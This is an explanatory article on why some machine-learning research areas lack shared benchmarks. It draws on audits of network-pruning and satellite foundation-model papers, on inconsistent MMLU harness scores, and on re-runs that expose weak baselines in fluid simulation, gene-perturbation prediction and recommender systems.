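# Benchmark scarcity in machine learning: why some research areas lack shared tests, and what follows

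## What a benchmark is and how a field can lack one

In machine learning, a benchmark is a test that many researchers share. It consists of a defined task, a fixed set of data, and an agreed rule for scoring a model's outputs. A group with a new method runs it on the test and compares its score with other groups' scores. If it beats the best earlier result, called the state of the art, the method counts as an advance. Some research areas have no such test. Others have hundreds of tests that nobody shares, or one that everybody runs differently, so a reader of two papers often cannot tell which method is better.

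A field can have plenty of data, code and published scores and still lack a benchmark. It therefore helps to define a benchmark before asking why some fields lack one, how the lack harms them, and what happens when someone creates one.

### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts, and use MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, as their example. The task is to name the digit, 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. The dataset, in its usual version, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Model builders may use the training images however they like, but may use the test images only for scoring. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly (or its complement, the error rate). The last part is a public ranking, which Yann LeCun, one of the creators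 of MNIST, kept on his website for several years. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces the February 1999 version, in which a simple linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0% and the best neural network 0.7%.

Written out, the score is an average over the n items of the test set:

error(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and yᵢ is the ground truth, meaning the correct digit. The term ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error rate on those 10,000 images is used to estimate how often the model would fail on new digits of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this estimate. The test items must be independent of the model, so that nobody has trained on them; they must be independent draws from one population; and there must be enough of them.

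MNIST's test images are public, so the first condition holds only if researchers behave well. Competition organisers often keep the test set hidden and score the entries themselves. In its 2006 to 2009 contest to predict film ratings, Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a running ranking and the other half to pick the winner.

*Uptake* belongs in the definition too. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) reserves the word for a dataset and metric that a community of researchers has picked up as its shared framework for comparing methods. This matters a good deal for scarcity, since anyone can post data, a scoring rule and an empty ranking. (Whether a high score reflects the quality that the test is named after, its construct validity, is a separate problem.)

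### Datasets, baselines, protocols and harnesses

A dataset is one part of a benchmark. The ImageNet database held about 32,000 categories of labelled pictures by the autumn of 2011, but researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a yearly competition that took 1,000 of those categories and added a fixed task and a scoring rule. One dataset can also support several benchmarks. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) gives the example of two tests on the same data, one to find the most accurate algorithm and one to find the fastest hardware that still reaches a minimum accuracy.

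A baseline is an existing or simple method that an author runs for comparison, like the linear classifier on LeCun's list. A paper can report a dozen baselines on data that no other group has used. Readers can then see how the methods rank when that author runs them, but not how they compare with the methods in other papers.

The test protocol is everything besides the data and metric that affects a score, including how the data is split and preprocessed, how much tuning each method gets, and how many times it runs. On the 1999 MNIST list, for example, straightening slanted digits beforehand cut the linear classifier's error from 12.0% to 8.4%. The number of runs matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set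 of 500 software-repair problems. The score from a single run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, while many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points.

An evaluation harness is shared, versioned software that applies the same protocol to any model, from the wording of the question to the final score. Researchers who work on coding agents also use "harness" to mean the program that wraps a model and gives it tools. That kind of harness is part of the system being tested. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares three of them and finds that the amount of text a model processes per solved task differs between them by up to a factor of forty.

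### Four kinds of lack

In the simplest case, a field lacks a benchmark because nobody has set up a common test. Marti, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) write in *Sionna Bench* that academic wireless communications has "no tradition of benchmarks so far", although its researchers routinely publish datasets and simulation code. They attribute this partly to good theory. Engineers could calculate the best performance any radio link could reach and judge a design by how close it came, so they had less need to compare designs with each other. Papers therefore tackled much the same problem in slightly different set-ups, and a growing number of methods were never compared.

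Marti and colleagues have started on the backlog with one problem, channel estimation, which is working out how a radio signal changed on its way to the receiver. They used AI coding agents to re-implement twenty methods from ten papers. Most of the methods, as published, did not fit the common set-up. Many could not fill in values between the measured points, and most handled either several antennas or several frequencies but not both, so the team wrote rules for adapting them. They warn readers not to judge the original paper by a low rank, which seems right, since its authors did not design their method for this test.

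Other fields have many benchmarks but no common core, a condition known as fragmentation. Language model evaluation is partly fragmented. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) pooled published results for 22,235 models and found 2,273 different benchmarks, of which the 25 most popular supplied barely a quarter of all results. That collection depends on what people chose to contribute, but a narrower search also found many benchmarks in use. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 in 61 reports from the large developers. Having many specialised tests does no harm if every model also takes the same few central ones, but it becomes a problem when two models have no test in common.

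Then there is shared data without a shared protocol. MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for a time it was the most quoted test of language models. In 2023 users noticed that the model LLaMA-65B scored far lower on the public ranking run by the company Hugging Face than in its developers' own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to software. The original MMLU code compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM, a harness from Stanford, gives credit only if the right letter is the model's most probable output of all. The harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, in the version then in use, compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Same questions, same models, three sets of scores (in percent):

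| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

Falcon-40B ranks last of the three under two programs and first under the other. EleutherAI's contributors soon fixed this case by changing their code to match the original, but such disagreements are common. *OLMES* (2024) lists published scores for another model, Llama2-7B, that range from 43.2 to 53.7 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 100,000 reported results. When more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. But for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported anything, so readers had no other score to compare.

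Finally, a field can lack a useful test because its methods have solved the one it has. The best models on MNIST now reach about 99.87%, which leaves only 13 errors in 10,000 images, so the test no longer separates good methods from better ones. These scores do not seem to come from memorising the test images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) mentions a new MNIST test set on which its makers observed no overfitting.

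Akhtar and colleagues call this saturation and tried to measure it on 60 language benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (the typical size of a chance difference) to get R, then compute exp(−R²). They class a value of 0.7 or more as high, which means the top five models are within about 0.6 standard errors of each other. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but that count depends on how they adjusted for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replaced the number of test items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100, and its standard errors become ten times larger. Using the true number of items hardly changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Benchmarks with hidden test sets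 were not visibly less saturated, though the sample included only four.

### What sharing a test buys

Suppose model A gets 420 of 500 items right (84.0%) and model B gets 404 of 500 (80.8%). Is A better?

If two groups tested the models on different sets of 500 items, the uncertainties of the two scores add up. With the formula that Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error of the difference is

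√(0.840 × 0.160 / 500 + 0.808 × 0.192 / 500) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The gap of 3.2 points is only 1.3 times that, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to +7.9. A may be better, or it may have been lucky.

That calculation is also too generous, because it assumes that both sets of items came from the same pool, which isn't true when groups collect their own. If B's items happened to be 3.2 points harder, the entire gap would be an artefact, and adding more items would not reveal it. Such differences can be large even when people work hard to avoid them. *Datasets* describes how Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original procedures as exactly as they could. Every model they tried scored lower on the new sets, by an amount equal to about five years of progress in the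 field, but the order of the models barely changed. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that rankings are the main benchmark result that applies beyond the original dataset, since the scores do not carry over.

Now suppose both models take the same 500 items. Both are right on 392 and both are wrong on 68. Of the remaining 40, only A is right on 28 and only B is right on 12. The 460 items where they agree don't show which model is better, so we can ignore them. If the models were equally good, each of the other 40 would be a coin toss, and A's lead over B would typically differ from zero by √40, or about 6.3 items. The actual lead is 28 − 12 = 16, about 2.5 times that. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time.

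With a shared test, the same scores lead to a different conclusion. Item difficulty no longer favours either model, because both answer the same items. The comparison is also less noisy. Miller shows that pairing the answers subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' scores from the variance of the difference, so it helps whenever models tend to find the same questions easy. Here the standard error falls from 2.4 points to about 1.3, and the smallest gap that would be significant at the 5% level falls from 4.7 points to 2.5. To get that precision from separate tests, each group would need about 1,800 items.

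A gap of this size is harder to detect in most real comparisons than in the example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. For model A, that is 1.6 points. A paired standard error of that size would mean about 68 disagreements instead of 40, and the 3.2-point gap would just miss the threshold. Averaging several answers to each question makes smaller gaps detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap at 11 points for unpaired scores, 8 for paired scores, and 2 to 4 for scores that are both paired and averaged.

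Scores reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different items. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the test, more than enough to matter for a gap like the one between A and B. Even when the items are identical, pairing requires each model's result on each question. A reader who has only the overall scores, 84.0 and 80.8, still knows that both models faced equally difficult questions but can't calculate the smaller standard error. Batzner and colleagues note that published evaluations rarely include standardised results for each question.

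## Counting comparisons in published papers: network pruning and satellite-image models

A shared test only helps if researchers use it. Two groups have checked this with some care by reading a field's papers and counting, one for neural network pruning in 2020 and one for models trained on satellite images in 2026. Both concluded that a reader cannot tell from the published papers which method is best.

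### Eighty-one papers on pruning

Pruning means removing parameters from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. Nearly all methods train the network until it stops improving, score each parameter for importance, delete the lowest-scoring ones, and then train what remains a little longer to recover the lost accuracy, a step called fine-tuning. A network f(x; W) with weights W becomes f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is a mask of zeros and ones that switches individual weights off and W′ is the set of weights after fine-tuning. Methods differ mostly in how they score parameters. The simplest, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero.

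Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, wanted to know which technique gives the best trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. They started from widely cited papers and the papers that cite them, and went through the latest proceedings of five large conferences. They then added every pruning paper that a collected paper claimed to compare with. Because of that last step, a comparison absent from their data is very probably absent from the literature too. The collection came to 81 papers, 79 from 2010 or later and two classics from the early 1990s. The team went through the papers by hand, took the results each one reported for its own method, and converted them to common units where they could. They say they are confident they made some isolated errors.

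The 81 papers contain results on 49 datasets and 132 architectures (network designs), in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the VGG-16 network on ImageNet, appears in 22 papers. Three of the six most common involve MNIST, the largely solved test of handwritten digits. Only 37 of the 81 papers have a result on any of the four most common combinations that don't involve MNIST.

Blalock and colleagues also recorded which earlier pruning methods each paper compared its own method with. More than a quarter of the papers compared with none, about another quarter with only one, and nearly all with three or fewer. The field had dozens of candidates for the best method that no later paper compared with. So few comparisons might have been enough if the field had acknowledged one best method at any time. Some papers also repeated earlier work, such as a 2015 paper that reintroduced the magnitude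 pruning Janowsky had described in 1989.

Laziness is only part of the explanation. An author who wants to compare with ten earlier methods, each with results on a different network and dataset, has to re-implement most of them. A fair comparison therefore takes more work as results in a field are spread across more networks and datasets.

### Why the same data was not enough

Even when two papers use the same network and dataset, their results may not be comparable, because each pruning method produces a curve of trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency. If one paper reports 76% accuracy at half the original size and the other reports 74% at a quarter of the size, either method could be better. To find out, a reader needs both curves, or at least one point from each at the same size, but most of the papers reported only one point per curve.

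The papers also measured efficiency differently, with some reporting the number of parameters removed and others the number of multiplications saved. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing which layers lost the parameters. For example, a network might have two layers. The first has 1,000 parameters and uses each of them at 1,000 positions in the image, while the second has 100,000 parameters and uses each once. The network has 101,000 parameters and performs 1.1 million multiplications. Removing half of the second layer's parameters shrinks the network by 49.5% but saves only 4.5% of the multiplications, while removing half of the first layer's parameters shrinks it by 0.5% but saves 45.5%.

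The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. When Blalock and colleagues pruned the network ResNet-18 on ImageNet, deleting the smallest weights across the whole network gave better accuracy at a given size than deleting the same share from every layer. At a given theoretical speedup, the layer-by-layer method was more accurate. Reporting only one of the two metrics would therefore have determined which method looked better.

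Even a single metric name could have several meanings. To most people who work on compression, a "compression ratio" is the original size divided by the new one, so a network cut to a quarter of its size has a ratio of 4. Many pruning authors used the term for the fraction removed, which gives the same network a ratio of 0.75. "Pruned: 80%" meant that 80% had been removed in some papers and that 80% remained in others. Three papers gave 371 million, 724 million and 1,500 million as the number of operations needed to run the same unpruned network, AlexNet, on ImageNet. Network names were also ambiguous, since many authors who wrote "VGG-16" had used a variant with layers removed, shrunk or added.

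The results also depend on the network that an author starts from. To test how much, Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-56 that differed only in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They pruned both copies by the global and the layer-by-layer method. The layer-by-layer method did not beat the global one on either copy. But if one paper had used the first copy with the global method and another had used the second with the layer-by-layer method, the weaker method would have looked better. This was true even for the change in accuracy from before pruning, which many authors report to cancel out the effect of the starting network.

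Differences like these matter because the methods often changed accuracy by much less than one percentage point. Almost no papers reported how much their results varied between runs. In one of the team's own settings, close to the point where accuracy collapses, two runs that differed only in their random seed reached 88% and 61%.

A few broad findings are clear even in this fragmented literature. Many pruning methods shrink a network a good deal with little loss of accuracy, and many beat deleting weights at random, at least when they delete a lot. Switching to a more efficient architecture usually helps more than pruning an inefficient one. So fragmented research can still establish large effects, but it can't reliably establish whether a new method beats the last one, which is the question most of these papers were written to answer.

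### One hundred and fifty-two papers on satellite models

A geospatial foundation model is a network trained once on many satellite images so that others can adapt it with little extra work to map crops, floods or buildings. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tried to determine from the literature which one is best. They collected 152 papers from 2019 to 2025, starting with those in two earlier surveys. They then followed citations through two scholarly databases, searched by keyword for older work that predates the term "foundation model", and added 26 papers that experts suggested or that turned up among new releases. They left out paywalled venues from which they could not gather data at scale.

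Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 Codex, extracted the benchmarks, scores, training data and code releases from each paper, and one author checked the paper wherever two passes disagreed. Five annotators then examined the output for 37 randomly chosen papers and agreed with 822 of the 921 entries they judged (89.3%). They had the most trouble with individual scores. A majority endorsed 30 of the 35 scores sampled, but any two annotators gave the same verdict only 68.1% of the time. Most disputes were about a score's label, meaning the protocol or share of training data behind it, and few were about the number itself. This weakens the audit, which relies on those labels to decide which scores should match.

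The benchmark counts are more reliable, since the annotators endorsed that field for all 37 papers. The 152 papers used 401 benchmarks in 1,046 evaluations, an average of 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. The three most popular benchmarks together accounted for 10.6% of all evaluations. Of the 143 papers with enough data to check, 50 (35%) used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The share was still 29% among papers from major journals and conferences, so low-quality papers don't explain this result.

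Some of the 50 may have had good reasons. A benchmark of ordinary satellite photographs is little use for testing a model built for radar images, and several researchers in the field argue that satellite data is too varied for a single set of tests. Corley and colleagues accept that different sensors and tasks need different tests, and they ask for a shared core only where a model's inputs allow it. But they argue that variety can't explain why papers report different results for the same model on the same benchmark.

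To describe how evenly researchers spread their evaluations over the 401 benchmarks, the audit uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income. If papers use n benchmarks x₁, x₂, …, xₙ times, with mean x̄, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The Gini coefficient, G, is the average difference in use between two benchmarks, divided by twice the mean. For five benchmarks with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 uses, the mean is 2, the differences over all ordered pairs add up to 40, and G = 40 / (2 × 25 × 2) = 0.4. Equal use gives 0, and a value near 1 means that one benchmark out of many gets almost all the use. For the satellite papers, G is 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.55. It has not risen steadily since 2023, which Corley and colleagues take as a sign that the field isn't converging on a common set of benchmarks.

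The coefficient alone is a poor measure of sharing, because G would be 0 both if every paper invented a benchmark that nobody else used and if every paper ran the same ten benchmarks. The overlap figures are better evidence. In an average paper, only 27% of the benchmarks came from the top ten. The number of benchmarks that appear in a single paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, although some of that growth may reflect a larger number of papers.

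### One label, two scores

Corley and colleagues also checked whether papers agree when they use the same benchmark. They grouped 11,488 extracted results by model, benchmark, metric, type of protocol and fraction of training data. They dropped generic baselines and object-detection benchmarks, where one metric name covers two different calculations. That left 252 groups with results from at least two papers. In 47 of them (18.7%), the highest and lowest scores were at least 5 percentage points apart, and in 18 (7.1%) they were at least 10 points apart. For comparison, repeating a run with a new random seed typically changes a score by about one point.

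One of the largest gaps between published scores for the same model is for CROMA on m-Cashew-Plantation, a benchmark for marking cashew plantations on satellite images. The metric is mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either of them covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. CROMA scores 30.1 in the paper that introduced DOFA, a rival model, and 62.2 in the paper on SatDiFuser, another rival.

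Both scores are labeled "linear". In a linear test, the researcher freezes the pretrained network and trains only a simple layer on top, so the score reflects what the network learned in pretraining. But marking areas on a map requires a decoder to turn the network's internal features back into an image, and decoders range from one layer to a sizeable network. SatDiFuser used UPerNet, a larger decoder that combines features from several depths. If DOFA used something simpler, the two papers ran different tests under the same name. Corley and colleagues could not confirm this because the papers describe their decoders in too little detail.

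Two other models on the same benchmark point the same way:

| Model | Lowest published score | Score in the SatDiFuser paper |
|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 | 62.2 |
| DOFA | 27.7 | 53.9 |
| Satlas | 25.1 | 49.1 |

All three models score about twice as high in the SatDiFuser paper, which suggests that something in its procedure raises every score and that the gap has little to do with CROMA. The models rank in the same order in both columns, but mixing scores from the two columns can reverse that order. A reader who took CROMA's score from the DOFA paper and Satlas's from the SatDiFuser paper would conclude that Satlas scores 19 points higher than CROMA, although it scores 13 points lower within the SatDiFuser paper.

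Other gaps seem to have other causes. GPT-4o's accuracy on UCMerced, a set of aerial photographs, is 43.5% in one paper and 88.8% in another, and neither paper establishes that the two tests used the same prompts or model version. In another case, a paper attributes its scores to the network ResNet-50, but the scores match those from an earlier experiment with the smaller ResNet-18.

None of this proves that anyone failed to replicate a result. That would require repeating an experiment with the same procedure and getting a different answer, and these papers seldom describe the procedure in enough detail to check. A large gap may come from two different tests. Most groups also agree closely, with a median gap of only 0.1 points, but this is less reassuring than it seems because authors often copy a baseline score from an earlier paper without saying so. A gap of zero may therefore reflect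 a single test quoted several times.

Corley and colleagues, who say that they have contributed to these problems themselves, make six recommendations:

1. Release the trained model under a named licence, or say what prevents it. (Of the 152 papers, 59 released no model, and 29 of those published code without one.)
2. Test on a shared core of benchmarks that suits the model's inputs and claimed uses.
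3. Mark every baseline score as copied or rerun, and give the source or the settings.
4. Report the mean and spread of at least three runs where that is affordable, and otherwise say that the result comes from one run.
5. Build one evaluation harness, maintained by a third party, that every model owner runs.
6. When a new model changes both the training data and the design, include a comparison that holds one of them fixed.

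The last of these concerns training data. Of 126 papers that name theirs, 94 used a combination of datasets that appears in no other paper. Even a perfectly fair benchmark would show only that one model beats another, so the reader still wouldn't know whether to copy its architecture or its data.

### What became of the remedies

After their audit of pruning papers, Blalock and colleagues asked researchers to test on at least three combinations of dataset and architecture, report both size and theoretical speedup, cover at least five levels of compression, and give means and standard deviations. They also released ShrinkBench, a free software library that supplies the starting networks, data, fine-tuning and metrics, so that researchers with a new method only have to write the rule for choosing which weights to delete.

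Some researchers adopted ShrinkBench. All the experiments in *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2021) ran on it, for example. Nobody seems to have counted its users, but it did not become the standard. Its public code page lists no numbered releases, and its examples and baselines are for image classifiers, so it offered little to people who later began pruning language models. Four years after the audit, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) still complained in *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* that the field had no standard benchmarks or metrics, and they built another benchmark, PruningBench. They used it to produce 645 pruned models from 16 methods. No method came first in all 13 of the resulting rankings, and plain magnitude pruning usually finished in the top five.

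Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, investigated why standards were so hard to reach. They found that most papers used the same starting network, but researchers chose their own fine-tuning settings, and fine-tuning had grown longer over the years. They tested the effect on rankings with L1-norm pruning, a basic 2017 method that deletes the image filters whose weights have the smallest total size. Its inventors had fine-tuned for 20 passes through the training data at a learning rate of 0.001. Wang and colleagues used 90 passes and started at 0.01. The method then reached 75.24% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network at a 2.31-fold speedup. They compared this with ten results from papers published from 2018 to 2021, none with a greater speedup. The 2017 method beat seven of them and came within 0.4 percentage points of the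 other three.

We therefore can't tell from the published numbers how much of the apparent progress came from better pruning. The old method may still be worse than its successors, since some of those might also improve with longer fine-tuning, and one of the seven it beat had only 30 passes. Wang and colleagues also deleted 95% of the filters in the layers they pruned and then fine-tuned at two learning rates. The higher rate gave 77.81% and the lower one 70.53%. With 180 extra passes the lower rate reached 77.33%, so most of the difference came from unfinished training. They recommend that researchers use identical fine-tuning for all methods. Where two methods come with different schedules, they suggest running each method with both.

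Much pruning research now concerns language models, and some habits there are better. Many authors start from Meta's Llama models and compare with the same two earlier methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. Both *EPTS* (2026) and *SAFE* (2025) follow the usual recipe for calibration data, the text a method uses to judge which weights matter, by taking 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from a web collection called C4. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) centres its comparison of six methods on the customary setting of removing half the parameters, because the best-known earlier papers all report their main results there. Some authors now rerun every baseline from its official code, as in *Ghosted Layers* (2026), or name the exact version of the evaluation harness, as in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025).

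Papers still differ in which tasks they use. *EPTS* lists seven, most of them commonsense or science questions, and Xu and colleagues list eight, six of which are also in *EPTS*. *MI-PRUN* (2026) lists ten, including several older tests of sentiment and sentence meaning. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) adds programming and mathematics. The only task on all four lists is ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. Four papers are too few to represent the field, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 count for language models.

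According to *The Structural Scalpel* (2025), pruning papers also score models with two different harnesses, lm-evaluation-harness and OpenCompass, which makes fair comparison difficult. The paper therefore reports the share of the original model's score that remains after pruning. This would work if switching harness multiplied every model's score by the same factor. In the MMLU results in the previous section, however, a change of harness cut LLaMA-65B's score by nearly a quarter and Falcon-40B's by about a twentieth. A pruned model's score may also change by a different factor from the original model's.

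Within a single harness, authors can still choose between two versions of accuracy, one of which adjusts for answer length. The main results in *GPrune-LLM* (2026) use whichever version is higher for each task, so scores for two methods in the same column may use different metrics. The paper discloses this and recalculates everything with one fixed version.

Metrics still disagree, but now the disagreement is between perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and scores on tasks. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, a method called FLAP has the best perplexity, at 7.97 against 8.37 for one version of Wanda, but Wanda leads on the eight tasks, with 68.1% against 66.5%. In a more extreme case from *GPTailor* (2025), when the search for layers to remove aimed at low perplexity, the score on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, fell from 54.43 to 23.89,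 about what guessing would give.

Two papers also suggest that the choice of pruning method is again not the most important factor. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) concludes that, for removing whole layers, the calibration matters more than the search algorithm, though its results come from a single random seed. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) finds that the rule for choosing weights matters less in larger models once the pruned model gets some repair training. Wang and colleagues found much the same for image networks, where the effect of fine-tuning was much larger than the differences between methods.

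It is too early to judge the six recommendations for satellite models, but work on a shared harness has begun. GEO-Bench provides fixed data splits and a toolkit, and proposes a common leaderboard. PANGAEA runs different models over a fixed list of tasks from one codebase, and the TerraTorch toolkit is a step in the same direction. Corley and colleagues do not count any of these as a harness yet. Researchers typically copy the code and write their own training procedure around the fixed data, so the optimiser, the learning rate and even the method of averaging scores over classes still differ from paper to paper.

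## Re-running published methods under one test procedure

Researchers can re-run published methods to find out whether a new method is better or whether its inventors gave it more training, a larger network or weak methods to compare against. They give each method the same data, the same metric and a similar amount of tuning, and add simple baselines that the original papers left out. Any gains that remain probably come from the method itself. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they gave a 2017 pruning method longer fine-tuning, and ShrinkBench was an attempt to make such comparisons easier.

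Larger re-runs exist for graph networks, fluid simulation, cell biology, recommender systems, and image search. The main causes of inflated gains identified in them are weak baselines, unequal tuning, and settings chosen on the test data.

### Weak baselines

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity, such as the speed of a fluid, changes over space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and time into short steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, so many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that applied machine learning to an equation from fluid mechanics and compared the method's speed with a standard solver's. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard solver.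 They judged the baseline weak in 60 of those 76 articles (79%), strong in 14 and doubtful in 2.

They applied two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many authors had generated their training data with a very accurate solver and then timed their less accurate network against that same solver. But the solver also runs faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, by using a coarser grid. On a flat square, going from 64 × 64 cells to 8 × 8 cuts the number of cells by a factor of 64. If the time steps can then be eight times longer, as they can in many solvers, the work falls by a factor of 512. A comparison that ignores accuracy would count this as a 512-fold speedup, even though the solver is the same.

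The second rule is to use a solver that is efficient for the equation. One article broke it by running two-dimensional code on a one-dimensional problem. Three others compared their network with a stronger solver in the results or appendix but reported the comparison with a weaker one in the abstract.

Judging a solver's efficiency takes expertise, and other experts might disagree, so McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the articles with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the neural network. The most-cited article had claimed a thousandfold speedup, which fell to sevenfold against a more efficient solver on a 7 × 7 grid. In the second-most-cited article, the network had been 24 times faster than the original baseline but was 10 times slower than the stronger one. The ten were mostly highly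 cited articles on simple shapes, so the seven-in-ten result is not an estimate for the whole field.

The review left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular type that researchers already know to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. McGreivy and Hakim used articles on these networks to check for selective reporting. Of the 76 reviewed articles that claimed a gain, 61 mentioned in the abstract how the method compared with a standard solver in speed or the amount of computation needed. Only 5 of 60 randomly sampled articles on physics-informed networks did so. Readers rarely learn about speed when the result is bad, so the methods look better in the published record than they are.

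Weak baselines also made progress look faster in cell biology. Biologists can turn a single gene up or down in a cell, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. Several groups have built deep-learning models to predict these changes without running the experiment. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of these models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five of the seven were foundation models, which their developers had first trained on large collections of single-cell measurements.

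The first test used an experiment in which biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The team repeated this with five random splits. One of their baselines simply adds the two separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y_A and y_B are the activity levels (on a logarithmic scale) after changing gene A or gene B alone, and y₀ is the level in untouched cells. This baseline uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had larger errors. None of the models was better than a baseline that always predicts no change at finding pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, which are scientifically the most interesting pairs.

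The second test used genes that were not perturbed in the training data. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even predicting the average of the training data. A linear model also trained on a separate perturbation experiment, in most cases on a different type of cell, consistently beat every other method.

Earlier papers had reported success partly because their baselines were weak. The linear baseline in the paper on scGPT, one of the foundation models, seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. CPA, another common baseline, by design can't handle unseen genes.

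Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran the models mostly on default settings, allowed at most three days of fine-tuning, and used four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. They asked the models' developers to check the code for mistakes. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the team kept the original version. Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, beat the deep models with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* found that plain averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

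There is still some disagreement about the metric. *PerturBench* (2024) objected that several of these comparisons, including an early version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, relied on mean squared error alone. The published version of that comparison also uses a correlation and gives the same overall result for pairs of genes. But some newer benchmarks find metrics on which foundation models perform better, and a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

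### Unequal tuning

A good baseline can also lose because nobody set it up properly. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found many such cases among recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles based on what users have liked before. They collected 18 papers on neural recommenders from four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018. They counted a paper as reproducible if they could get working code and at least one of the original datasets with its split into training and test parts. Only 7 qualified, even after writing to all the authors and waiting 30 days. Simple methods often beat 6 of the 7.

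One of these simple methods recommends items similar to those a user already likes. It calculates the similarity of items i and j as

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

where r_i is a list with one entry per user, 1 for those who chose item i and 0 for the rest. The number h reduces the similarity of items that few people have chosen. Suppose that one person chose two obscure films and nobody else chose either. With h = 0 their similarity is 1, the maximum, on the evidence of a single user. With h = 10 it falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. Two films that the same 100 people chose go only from 1 to 100/110, or about 0.91.

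A 2018 paper on a neural method called CMN included this baseline but left out h. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues put h back and tried 35 combinations of settings for each baseline. They then hid one item that each user had chosen and checked whether it appeared among the top five recommendations. The simple method succeeded for 81.2% of users on a dataset of scientific articles, against 80.7% for CMN, and for 69.7% on a dataset from the website Pinterest, against 68.7%. On a third dataset, CMN beat all the personalized baselines, but it succeeded for only 42.0% of users, while recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded for 54.3%.

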